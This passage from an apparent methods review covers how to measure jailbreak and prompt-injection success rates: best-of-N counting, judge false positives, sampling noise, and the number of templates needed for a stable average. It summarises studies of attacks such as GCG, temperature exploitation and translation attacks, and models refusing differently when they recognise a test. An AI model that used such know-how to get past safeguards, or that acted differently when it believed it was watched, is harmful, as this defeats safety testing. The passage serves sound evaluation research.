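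Feng and colleagues identified 5,000 neurons in one of the models, QwQ-32B, that were linked to mentions of testing, and held their activity at the level normal for other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused less often. But refusals also fell in runs where it had not originally mentioned a test, and the mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half of the fall came from a part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal directly. So a model that writes "this is a test" and then refuses may not be refusing because of that thought.

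Compliance may also depend on what kind of test the model takes the prompt to be. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. A template that a model recognises as a test could therefore raise or lower the ASR.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

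To separate the effects of vocabulary and meaning, a tester could write four versions of a request on each subject: harmful and harmless, each in sinister and in neutral language, all in the same real-world setting. If refusals depend on vocabulary rather than meaning, the model should refuse the harmless request in sinister language about as often as the harmful one. The tester could ask people to rate how harmful a request seems, showing each person only one version, and ask the model to restate each request in a separate conversation to check that it understood.

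To test whether gaps in training coverage explain the different answers, researchers need to control the training. They could train copies of an open model to refuse requests, using only examples written as commands, then test them on commands, questions and indirect requests that use the same key words. If coverage is the cause, adding some questions to the training data should reduce failures on new questions more than adding the same number of commands would.

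For learned wordings, researchers could write pairs of equivalent requests, publish one of each pair at random and withhold the other. The effect of publication would then be

(published ASR − withheld ASR) in models trained after publication − (published ASR − withheld ASR) in models trained before it

The random choice removes the selection problem in the Aithos comparison, and results from the earlier models show whether the two sets were equally difficult to begin with.

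Researchers could also test the same template as a bare benchmark prompt and within a realistic conversation, using harmful and harmless requests in both. A higher refusal rate for harmful requests in the bare version would suggest that the model was reacting to the test, but the longer conversation could also have distracted it. On open models, researchers could check this by suppressing the internal activity linked to test recognition while preserving the part that promotes refusal, as Feng and colleagues did.

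## Counting success once, on average or in any attempt

The same responses can make wording look unimportant or decisive, depending on how a tester counts successes. If one successful attempt is enough to count as a success, the success rate rises with repeated attempts as well as with new wordings, so the tester has to work out how much the extra attempts would have added with the wording unchanged.

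### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although the chance on each attempt is still 1%.

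Some requests in a test are easier to get answered than others, so the expected any-success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K over the requests, where pᵢ is the chance of success on request i. Putting the average chance into the formula instead usually gives a much higher number.

Two invented models show how much the one-shot rate and the any-success rate can differ. On model X, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. On model Y, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both models have a one-shot rate of 10%, but after 20 attempts at each request, model X has an any-success rate of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, while model Y still has 10%. For a given average, the any-success rate is highest when all requests have the same chance of success and lowest when each one either always or never succeeds. A one-shot rate of 10% is therefore compatible with any-success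 rates from 10% to 88% after 20 attempts.

Real models fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first prediction is nearly right, but the second is far too high, as one would expect if some cases are much harder than others. The three rates do not show how much of the increase came from trying different attacks and how much from chance.

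### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

An attack that succeeds less often on one attempt can succeed more often over many, because the result also depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared three attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. One attack randomly changes letters and capitals in the request, and another uses a trained model to write text to add to it. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes had a lower success rate than the trained attack on one attempt but a higher one by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attack.

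To predict such curves from fewer attempts, Feng, Liu and colleagues assume that the chances for individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this leads to

any-success rate ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the shape of the distribution near zero. With an α of 0.4, for example, doubling the number of attempts removes about a quarter of the requests that have not yet succeeded.

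They fitted the distribution to 100 attempts per request and predicted the rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method that puts each request's observed success rate into the K-attempt formula. The simpler method fails because it assumes that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% probability of showing no success in 100 attempts, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000.

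The Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a model reliably refuses some requests, predictions far beyond the measured number of attempts would be too high.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model, by changing how many attempts each was allowed. With one response per request, a fictional-scenario template succeeded on 32% of 50 requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed the template five responses, with its text unchanged, and the rewriting attack only one search of up to five rounds, the template's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. That fall may be due to fewer starting points, fewer attempts, or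 both.

### A best-of-392 rate against a one-shot rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attacks in which unequal counting could account for most of the difference in success rates. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

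The 89% came from 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, the team ran 500 steps of the search and took a single response to the final string. The 89% is close to an any-success rate over 392 attempts, while GCG's 31% is a one-shot rate. A request with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

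They then tested whether the settings themselves made the models less safe. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, on Llama 2 7B and 13B. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20% in most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The any-success rate over 49 responses rose with temperature.

The results for individual requests explain why. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it also moved more of them from practically zero to a small positive chance. The average hardly changed, but a request whose chance of success rises from 0% to 2% per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. In effect, raising the temperature made the models less like model Y and more like model X.

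Reports therefore also need to consider temperature and the number of attempts together. Most of these settings would have looked about equally safe in a test with one response per request, but would have shown large differences in a test with 49.

### Plain repetition as the baseline

Studies often compare an attack that gets many attempts with a plain request that gets one. A large study by Chu and colleagues did this for 17 attacks on eight models, with about 50 attempts for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the study, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported success rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

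The judges were different, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. The 83% is a poor measure of danger, because many of the 160 requests were barely harmful. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly violate the OpenAI policy behind that category. The attacks were tested on the same requests, though, so this flaw affects both sides of the comparison.

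Nguyen and colleagues obtained a similar result at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to a Qwen3 judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal manual check put the rate at about 42%. The two looser methods gave 80% and 100%, partly because they counted some incoherent responses as successes. None of the eight attacks in the main experiment exceeded 30% on this model with the Qwen3 judge, but they had at most 25 responses per request.

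It follows that a set of K templates should get credit for its wording only if it beats K repetitions of one wording, with the same temperature and judge:

gain from wording = any-success rate over K templates − any-success rate over K repetitions

A third invented model, Z, shows what this subtraction adds. Each request to Z succeeds in exactly two of 20 templates and always fails in the other 18. The successes are spread evenly across the templates, so each template has a success rate of 10%. On models X and Y, the choice of template makes no difference.

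| Model | One attempt | 20 templates, once each | One template, 20 times | Gain from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: every request has a 10% chance | 10% | 88% | 88% | 0 points |
| Y: a tenth of requests always succeed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Z: each request succeeds in two templates | 10% | 100% | 10% | 90 points |

Wording has no effect on model X's results and fully determines model Z's, but without the repetitions the two models look almost equally sensitive to it.

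The right text to repeat depends on the claim. Repeating the plain request shows how much an attacker gains by using templates at all, while repeating the best single template shows how much the attacker gains by switching between templates. The second comparison is the better test of whether an evaluation needs several templates, because one strong template could easily beat the repeated plain request even if the other 19 added nothing.

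Zhou and colleagues ran such a baseline for their rewordings, but at temperature 0, where it is easy to beat. The repetitions should use the temperature that the attacker would face or choose. Users can raise the temperature through many APIs, but usually not in an ordinary chat window.

Passing this test shows that some change of wording matters, but a random change might have worked just as well. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger baseline, an attack that randomly perturbs the request. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes a similar argument outside red teaming, about experiments that change one feature of a prompt. It suggests that the effect of a change should probably exceed the variation from repeating the same prompt, but its main baseline is a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text.

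### Requiring every attempt to succeed

The opposite rule counts an attack as successful only if it works every time. If a request succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, all of them succeed with probability p^k. Requiring two successes out of two gives a rate of 1% for model X and 10% for model Y. Model Y therefore looks far more vulnerable under this rule, whereas model X does when one success is enough.

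Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, built this rule into an evaluation method called CAS-eval, short for Consistency for Attack Success. They tested four automated attacks on five open models. They report in their summary that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to succeed more than once. In the detailed results, rates fell by 12 to 24 points when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

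Monteuuis and colleagues attribute these drops entirely to randomness in the judge, so the drops do not show that the attacks themselves were unreliable. CAS-eval uses several verdicts from the judge, and these vary when the judge's temperature is above 0. With the temperature set to 0, the rate was the same for ten verdicts as for one. The size of the test is unclear, since one passage mentions ten prompts and an appendix gives 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed result would move the rate for a single run by ten percentage points.

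Their companion method, CAS-gen, comes closer to testing whether an attack works reliably. It sends each candidate prompt to the target model several times and keeps the prompt only if the judge marks every response as harmful. When the requirement was raised from one success to ten, the share of prompts that later passed ten verdicts in a row rose by 12 to 30 points. The stricter selection apparently removed borderline prompts that had passed once by luck.

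### Matching the rule to the question

Typical users mostly try once, so the right measure for them is the average one-shot success rate, with each wording weighted by how often people use it. This rate also predicts the total amount of harmful output. If users send a million such requests to each model, X and Y will each produce about 100,000 harmful responses, even though their scores under the any-success rule are very different.

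A persistent attacker can keep trying, so the any-success rate is more realistic. NIST drew the same lesson from experiments on hijacking AI agents through instructions hidden in their data. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate in those experiments rose from 57% to 80% when the evaluators repeated the attacks. But the any-success rate should be reported with the number of attempts, which should reflect how many an attacker could make before running out of money or losing access. An attacker who cannot tell correct instructions from wrong ones also gains less from 392 responses than the any-success rate suggests.

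Nobody knows exactly how many attempts an attacker can make, so success rates at several numbers of attempts are more useful than a rate at one. A 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published rates for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

The all-success rule suits tests of whether an exploit is dependable enough to build into software or pass on to others. Such a test should collect a new response for every attempt, because judging one response repeatedly only measures the judge's consistency. It should also include small changes to the template's text, since an exploit that works ten times out of ten in one exact wording may fail when someone retypes it with different punctuation.

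## Separating the effect of wording from judge error and random sampling

Two templates can have different attack success rates even if the target model is equally vulnerable to both. The judge may make more mistakes on the responses to one of them, or random sampling may produce more successes for one than the other. A tester has to estimate both effects before attributing the remaining difference to the wording.

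### How judge errors create a difference between templates

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it marks as successes.

Suppose a share a of the responses to a template are real successes. The judge correctly marks TPR × a of all responses as successes. The other 1 − a are failures, and it wrongly marks FPR × (1 − a) of all responses as successes too. The expected reported rate, which Chouldechova and colleagues derive in the same way, is therefore

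reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In a hypothetical case, two templates both have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of the real successes for each. Failed attacks with the first template mostly end in flat refusals, and the judge mistakes only 2% of them for successes. When attacks with the second template fail, the model rambles on the subject without helping, and the judge mistakes 10% of these failures for successes.

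| | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes counted | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% |
| Failures counted as successes | 0.02 × 95% = 1.9% | 0.10 × 95% = 9.5% |
| Reported rate | 6.4% | 14.0% |

The second template looks more than twice as effective as the first. False positives matter most when real successes are rare, because almost every response is then a failed attack that the judge could wrongly count as a success.

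A judge with the same overall accuracy on two sets of responses can still distort a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet its labels give rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second.

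Judge errors can also make a real difference look smaller. If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for both templates, the reported difference is the real one multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a real difference of ten percentage points shrinks to eight.

The any-success rate is especially vulnerable to judge error, because every attempt is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would mark an attack as successful on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if no attempt really succeeded. The calculation assumes independent errors, but a judge probably makes repeated mistakes on the same requests, which would lower the figure.

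### One set of attacks, three judging procedures

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judging procedure matters by running eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 AdvBench requests. One of their three judging methods, keyword matching, counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Another used a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, which gave each response a risk score and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

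The third judge was a language model, Qwen3-30B, using the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. It classified each response as a refusal or not, then rated how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it was from 1 to 5. A refusal scored 0 and any other response scored (s + c − 2)/8. Scores above 0.5 again counted as successes, so a response rated 3 on both scales, which scores exactly 0.5, did not count.

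The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of request and model that counted as successes.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with scoring instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional-scenario template | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

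Translation ranked best of the eight attacks under the first two procedures and worst under the third. For this attack, the team translated each request into four languages and the responses back into English. They read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier procedure had selected and found that 31 translated the request back instead of answering it. Responses of this form contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching mistakenly counts them as successes.

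No fixed correction would reconcile the three procedures, because the classifier gave a much higher rate than Qwen3 for translation and a much lower one for the fictional scenario. The procedures also disagree partly because they define success differently, since keyword matching measured only whether the model refused. The rates alone are not enough to calculate each judge's true and false positive rates, which would require human labels for the individual responses.

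The sample is small, and Nguyen and colleagues neither repeated the full experiment nor tested for statistical significance. For a single model, a rate of 32% on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 points, so many of the smaller gaps between attacks could be due to chance, though the 93-point gap for translation could not. Qwen3-30B helped write the prompts for the persuasion attack, so its judgments may be biased in favour of that attack.

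The two attacks swapped places when the team changed the number of attempts and the structure of the search, even though the Qwen3 judge stayed the same. A better judge would therefore not have solved every problem with the comparison.

### How judges compare with people

Estimating a judge's error rates requires responses that people have labelled. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on two such datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out refusals, which makes it harder to judge. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so their differences come mainly from their methods.

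JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both JailbreakQR (92.3% accuracy, 5.8% false positive rate) and JailMeter-Eva (95.2% accuracy, 3.9% false positive rate). The StrongREJECT method came second. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on JailMeter-Eva, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successful were actually successful.

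These figures imply a TPR of about 75% and an FPR of about 12% for the JailbreakBench judge, compared with 92% and 3.9% for JADES. For a template with a true rate of 5%, the formula gives a reported rate of about 15% with the JailbreakBench judge and 8% with JADES. Even the best of the six judges could noticeably inflate a low rate. The inflation would be smaller in a test where most failed attacks ended in plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

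Mu reports error rates for each dataset, not for each attack, so readers cannot tell which templates cause errors in which judges. The team behind each dataset also proposed one of the six judges. JADES came from the JailbreakQR team, which may have helped it on that dataset, but it also performed best on the other one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance. People labelled 6,642 responses that four open models gave to plain requests and four kinds of attack. Four established judges did only slightly better than guessing, on average, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each model and attack. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. On plain requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was correct about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

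How the researchers selected responses explains much of the contrast with Mu's results. They labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had marked as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. This selection removes the easy refusals and collects one judge's mistakes, which other judges are likely to share. The near-random accuracy therefore does not apply to all responses. But an ASR counts only responses that a judge has marked as harmful, so errors among them matter a great deal.

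In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. That attack tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a failed attempt as a success. The correction is crude for a rate that counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds, because a request with 20 flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. It also ignores the successes that the judge missed.

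Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT classifiers on 5.27 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. The HarmBench classifier generally gave higher success rates, as expected from its looser definition of success. But the gap varied widely and reached 25 percentage points for some attacks, so changing the judge could change which attack looks most effective.

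An automated judge that makes more errors on one model than another can change the conclusion of a comparison. In one case, a judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% of 313 requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had wrongly counted more of Claude's safe responses as harmful than of o1's.

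### Rewording the judge's instructions

When a language model acts as the judge, its verdicts depend on the wording of its own prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses with twelve sets of instructions. Each set asked for either a separate assessment of each claim or one overall verdict, and some sets also gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all twelve sets defined harm in the same way.

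The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With method and role held fixed, rewording changed this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. The third wording gave the highest share in all four combinations of method and role, which suggests that its phrasing made the judge stricter and that the differences were not just noise.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their average harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. People can often disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, so the judge's wording has more influence on those ratings. A test without copyright requests would probably give much more stable results.

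Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which judge wording is most accurate. Using the same judge instructions for every template would not fully solve the problem, because their effect depends on the responses being judged. The twelve judge prompts moved GPT-4.1's rate by only 2.1 points, compared with 24.2 for DeepSeek V3. If one template produced mostly borderline responses and another mostly clear refusals, a stricter judge would raise the rate for the first and barely affect the second. The study used only plain requests, so the size of this effect on template comparisons is unknown.

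### Random variation in the responses

Even with a perfect judge, chance can look like an effect of wording. Suppose a request has the same probability p of success in two templates and gets one response in each. The probability that it succeeds in one template and fails in the other is

2p(1 − p)

If two templates each have a 10% chance of succeeding on a request, and responses are sampled independently, the outcome will differ between the templates for 18% of such requests. If each has a 50% chance, it will differ for half of them. A tester who samples only one response for each combination of template and request could easily mistake these random differences for interactions between templates and requests.

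Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran each of 384 attacks 50 times with its text unchanged to measure how much results varied when the wording stayed the same. Many attacks almost never succeeded, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. A single run records each attack only as a success or a failure, so it sometimes makes a weak attack look effective and a strong one look useless.

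To test whether this loss of information matters, they gave a language model pairs of similar attacks with different results and had it use the contrast to improve the program that generated the attacks. The program improved more when the pairs were chosen by their success rates over 50 runs than when they were chosen by a single run. This would be expected if many of the single-run contrasts were due to luck, though the comparison used only one target model.

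The study used 384 attacks so that the average success rate would have a margin of error of at most five percentage points. It limited each attack to 50 runs mainly because of cost, and reports that further runs hardly changed the estimates. But for an attack that succeeds half the time, 50 runs still leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. GPT-4o was both the target and the judge, at temperature 1 in each role, so some of the variation between runs of the same attack may come from the judge.

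Averaging over many requests reduces the effect of chance, but how much remains depends on how the success probabilities vary across requests. On model X from the earlier example, where every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, two equally effective templates tested once on 50 requests would differ by at least ten percentage points more than 10% of the time. On model Y, where each request either always or never succeeds, they would not differ. Both models have the same one-shot success rate, so a tester needs repeated runs to know how much of a gap chance could explain.

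### Why temperature 0 is not a full cure

At temperature 0, a model always picks the token with the highest score, which removes deliberate randomness. Repeated runs can still differ because computers round during calculations, so the order of additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101.

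*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains why the ranking of tokens changes between runs. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the hardware adds up numbers. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token scores depending on what else the server is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

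In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the same response to a fixed prompt when it ran alone and in three kinds of batch, but in a batch of eight its response differed from the 58th token onward. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that output also varies with the type and number of processors, and that calculating with more digits nearly eliminates the variation. The problem affects judges too, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists them among the uses where people wrongly assume that output is repeatable.

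In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the effect of random sampling on refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Even at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received more than one label, and at temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% did.

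Some of these changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses all five times for 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for only one. Zhou and colleagues found no new failures in repeats at temperature 0. Larsen's figures are higher partly because Larsen counts any change of label, including one from refusal to partial compliance.

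Temperature 0 can also make a tiny effect of wording look decisive, a problem that better hardware would not fix. Suppose rewording a template lowers the chance that a response opens with a refusal from 51% to 49%. The success rate would barely change at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the model could switch from always refusing to always complying.

### Differences in the set-up

Technical details can also change the rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests, using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The any-success rate was 77% in their reference set-up, 85% with another published version of the chat format, 71% with the model's weights stored at lower precision, and 47% without the system prompt. With 100 requests, chance alone could explain the eight-point rise but is very unlikely to explain the 30-point drop.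 On Llama 2 7B, a mistake in how the attack handled a blank character reduced the rate from 91% to 63%.

The choice of requests adds more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues found published evaluations that used as few as 40 requests from a larger benchmark, often without explaining the choice. Even a well-chosen sample may be too small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. If a tester compares two templates using results from separate papers, all these differences can look like effects of the templates.

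### A procedure for separating the effects

A tester can separate wording, chance and judge error by changing one thing at a time:

1. Send the same requests in every template, with the same model version, chat format, system prompt and temperature. Collect several responses to each combination and save them all.
2. Measure the effect of chance by comparing repeated runs of one template. If outcomes change for 18% of requests between two runs of the same template and for 20% between two templates, wording explains very little of the change.
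3. Run the judge again on the saved responses, first with the same instructions and then with reworded ones. Because the responses are fixed, any change in the verdicts comes from the judge.
4. For each template, have people label a random sample of the responses that the judge marked as successes and another of those it marked as failures. They should see the original request but not the template or the judge's verdict.
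5. Use these labels to estimate the true rate for each template separately.

For the last step, the calculation is

true rate = (share marked as successes × share of these that people confirm) + (share marked as failures × share of these that people call successes)

Suppose the tester in the invented case at the start collected 1,000 responses to each template. For the second template, the judge marks 140 responses as successes, and people confirm 45 of them (32%). People also find five real successes among the other 860 (0.6%). The estimated success rate is 0.14 × 32% + 0.86 × 0.6%, or about 5%. For the first template, the judge marks 64 responses as successes, and people confirm 45 of them and find five more among the other 936. That also gives an estimate of 5%, so the apparent difference between the templates disappears once judge error is corrected.

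Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a judge that is badly wrong about one template, but not to measure a low rate precisely. If people check 100 of the 860 responses marked as failures and find no successes, as many as 3% of the 860 could still be successes. That would be about 26 responses, more than half as many as the 50 real successes among all 1,000. When success is rare, most of the checking should therefore go to responses that the judge marked as failures.

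## How many templates a stable average needs

Correcting for judge error gives an accurate success rate for each template in a test. The average of those rates can still mislead, because a tester who had picked other templates would have got a different average. This uncertainty depends on how much success rates differ between templates and how many templates the tester used. Adding requests does little to reduce it.

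The calculation is simplest for the average one-shot rate. Any-success rates behave differently, since each added template can only raise them.

### The error of an average

Suppose a tester inserts each of N requests into each of T templates, collects one response to each combination, and scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Each score is then the sum of four parts:

score = overall rate + template effect + request effect + remainder

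The template effect is the gap between one template's success rate and the overall rate, and the request effect is the same gap for one request. The remainder covers everything else, including interactions between templates and requests, random variation in the responses and inconsistent judging.

The average of all the scores contains the averages of T template effects, N request effects and TN remainders. When someone averages k independent values, the variance of the average is the variance of a single value divided by k. Therefore

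variance of the average ASR = template variance/T + request variance/N + remaining variance/(TN)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the rate the tester would find with every template and request of the same kind.

N does not appear in the template term, so adding requests cannot reduce it. If a test's only template works five points better than most, the result will be about five points too high whether the test uses 100 requests or 100,000.

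In a hypothetical example, the overall ASR is 20%, so the variance of a single score is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Of this, 0.0025 comes from the templates, whose success rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Another 0.04 comes from the requests, and the remaining variance is 0.1175. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 calls to the target model.

| Templates | Requests | Template term | Request term | Remaining term | Standard error |
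|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00250 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00050 | 0.00020 | 0.00012 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00025 | 0.00040 | 0.00012 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00013 | 0.00080 | 0.00012 | 3.2 points |

The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage treats the 1,000 scores as independent, so it gives √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points, for all four designs. With one template, the real standard error is four times as large. If template effects follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval from the usual formula would then contain the true rate only about 37% of the time. With 10,000 requests, that would fall to 12%, because the interval narrows while the error from the template stays the same.

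Messing shows the same problem with real data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, and language models scored the same pairs. When Messing used one judge model and one wording of its instructions, the usual 95% intervals worked reasonably well with 100 pairs per sample. With 2,000 pairs, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings in the study.

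Tests of AI agents have a similar limit, with scaffolds in place of templates. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine of their 22 benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. With so few scaffolds, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

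### Spending a fixed number of calls

In the invented case, the error is smallest with about eight templates and 125 requests. The general rule for this design is

best number of templates = √(number of calls × template variance / request variance)

The exact number matters little. Eight templates give a standard error of 2.7 points, barely better than five or ten.

A tester with plenty of requests can lower the standard error by sending each request in only one template. With 1,000 different requests spread evenly over 20 templates, it falls to 1.7 points, because the request variance is divided by 1,000 instead of 50. But no request appears in two templates, so the tester learns nothing about interactions. Many benchmarks also have only a few hundred requests.

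Collecting repeated responses to the same prompt does little to make the average more precise, because it reduces only the random part of the remaining variance, which is already small. Five responses to each combination of ten templates and 100 requests would lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.6 points at best. Spreading the same 5,000 calls over 20 templates and 250 requests would lower it to 1.8. Testers still need repeats to separate the effect of wording from chance, but they can collect them on a small part of the data.

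### How much templates differ

To keep the template term below a chosen standard error, a tester needs

number of templates = (standard deviation between templates / chosen standard error)²

rounded up. This number rises with the square of the standard deviation, so there is no single right number of templates.

| Standard deviation between templates | Templates for an error of 2 points | Templates for an error of 1 point |
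|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7 | 25 |
| 11 points | 31 | 121 |
| 20 points | 100 | 400 |

Published results suggest that the smallest of these values is more realistic for ordinary rewording than for a change of attack. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the standard deviation across the five forms of a request was between about one and six points, depending on the model. Maple and colleagues report average unsafe rates for six categories of attack, and these rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If eleven attacks differed this much, their average would have a template error of 3.3 points, however many requests the tester used.

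Both estimates are rough because they come from five or six values and include some random variation. The figures from Maple and colleagues are also averages over eight models, which probably makes the attacks look more alike than they would on a single model. An error of two points is useful only if the ASR is fairly high. If the ASR is 3%, the tester needs a smaller error, although templates will probably also differ by fewer points.

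### Estimating the variances with a pilot

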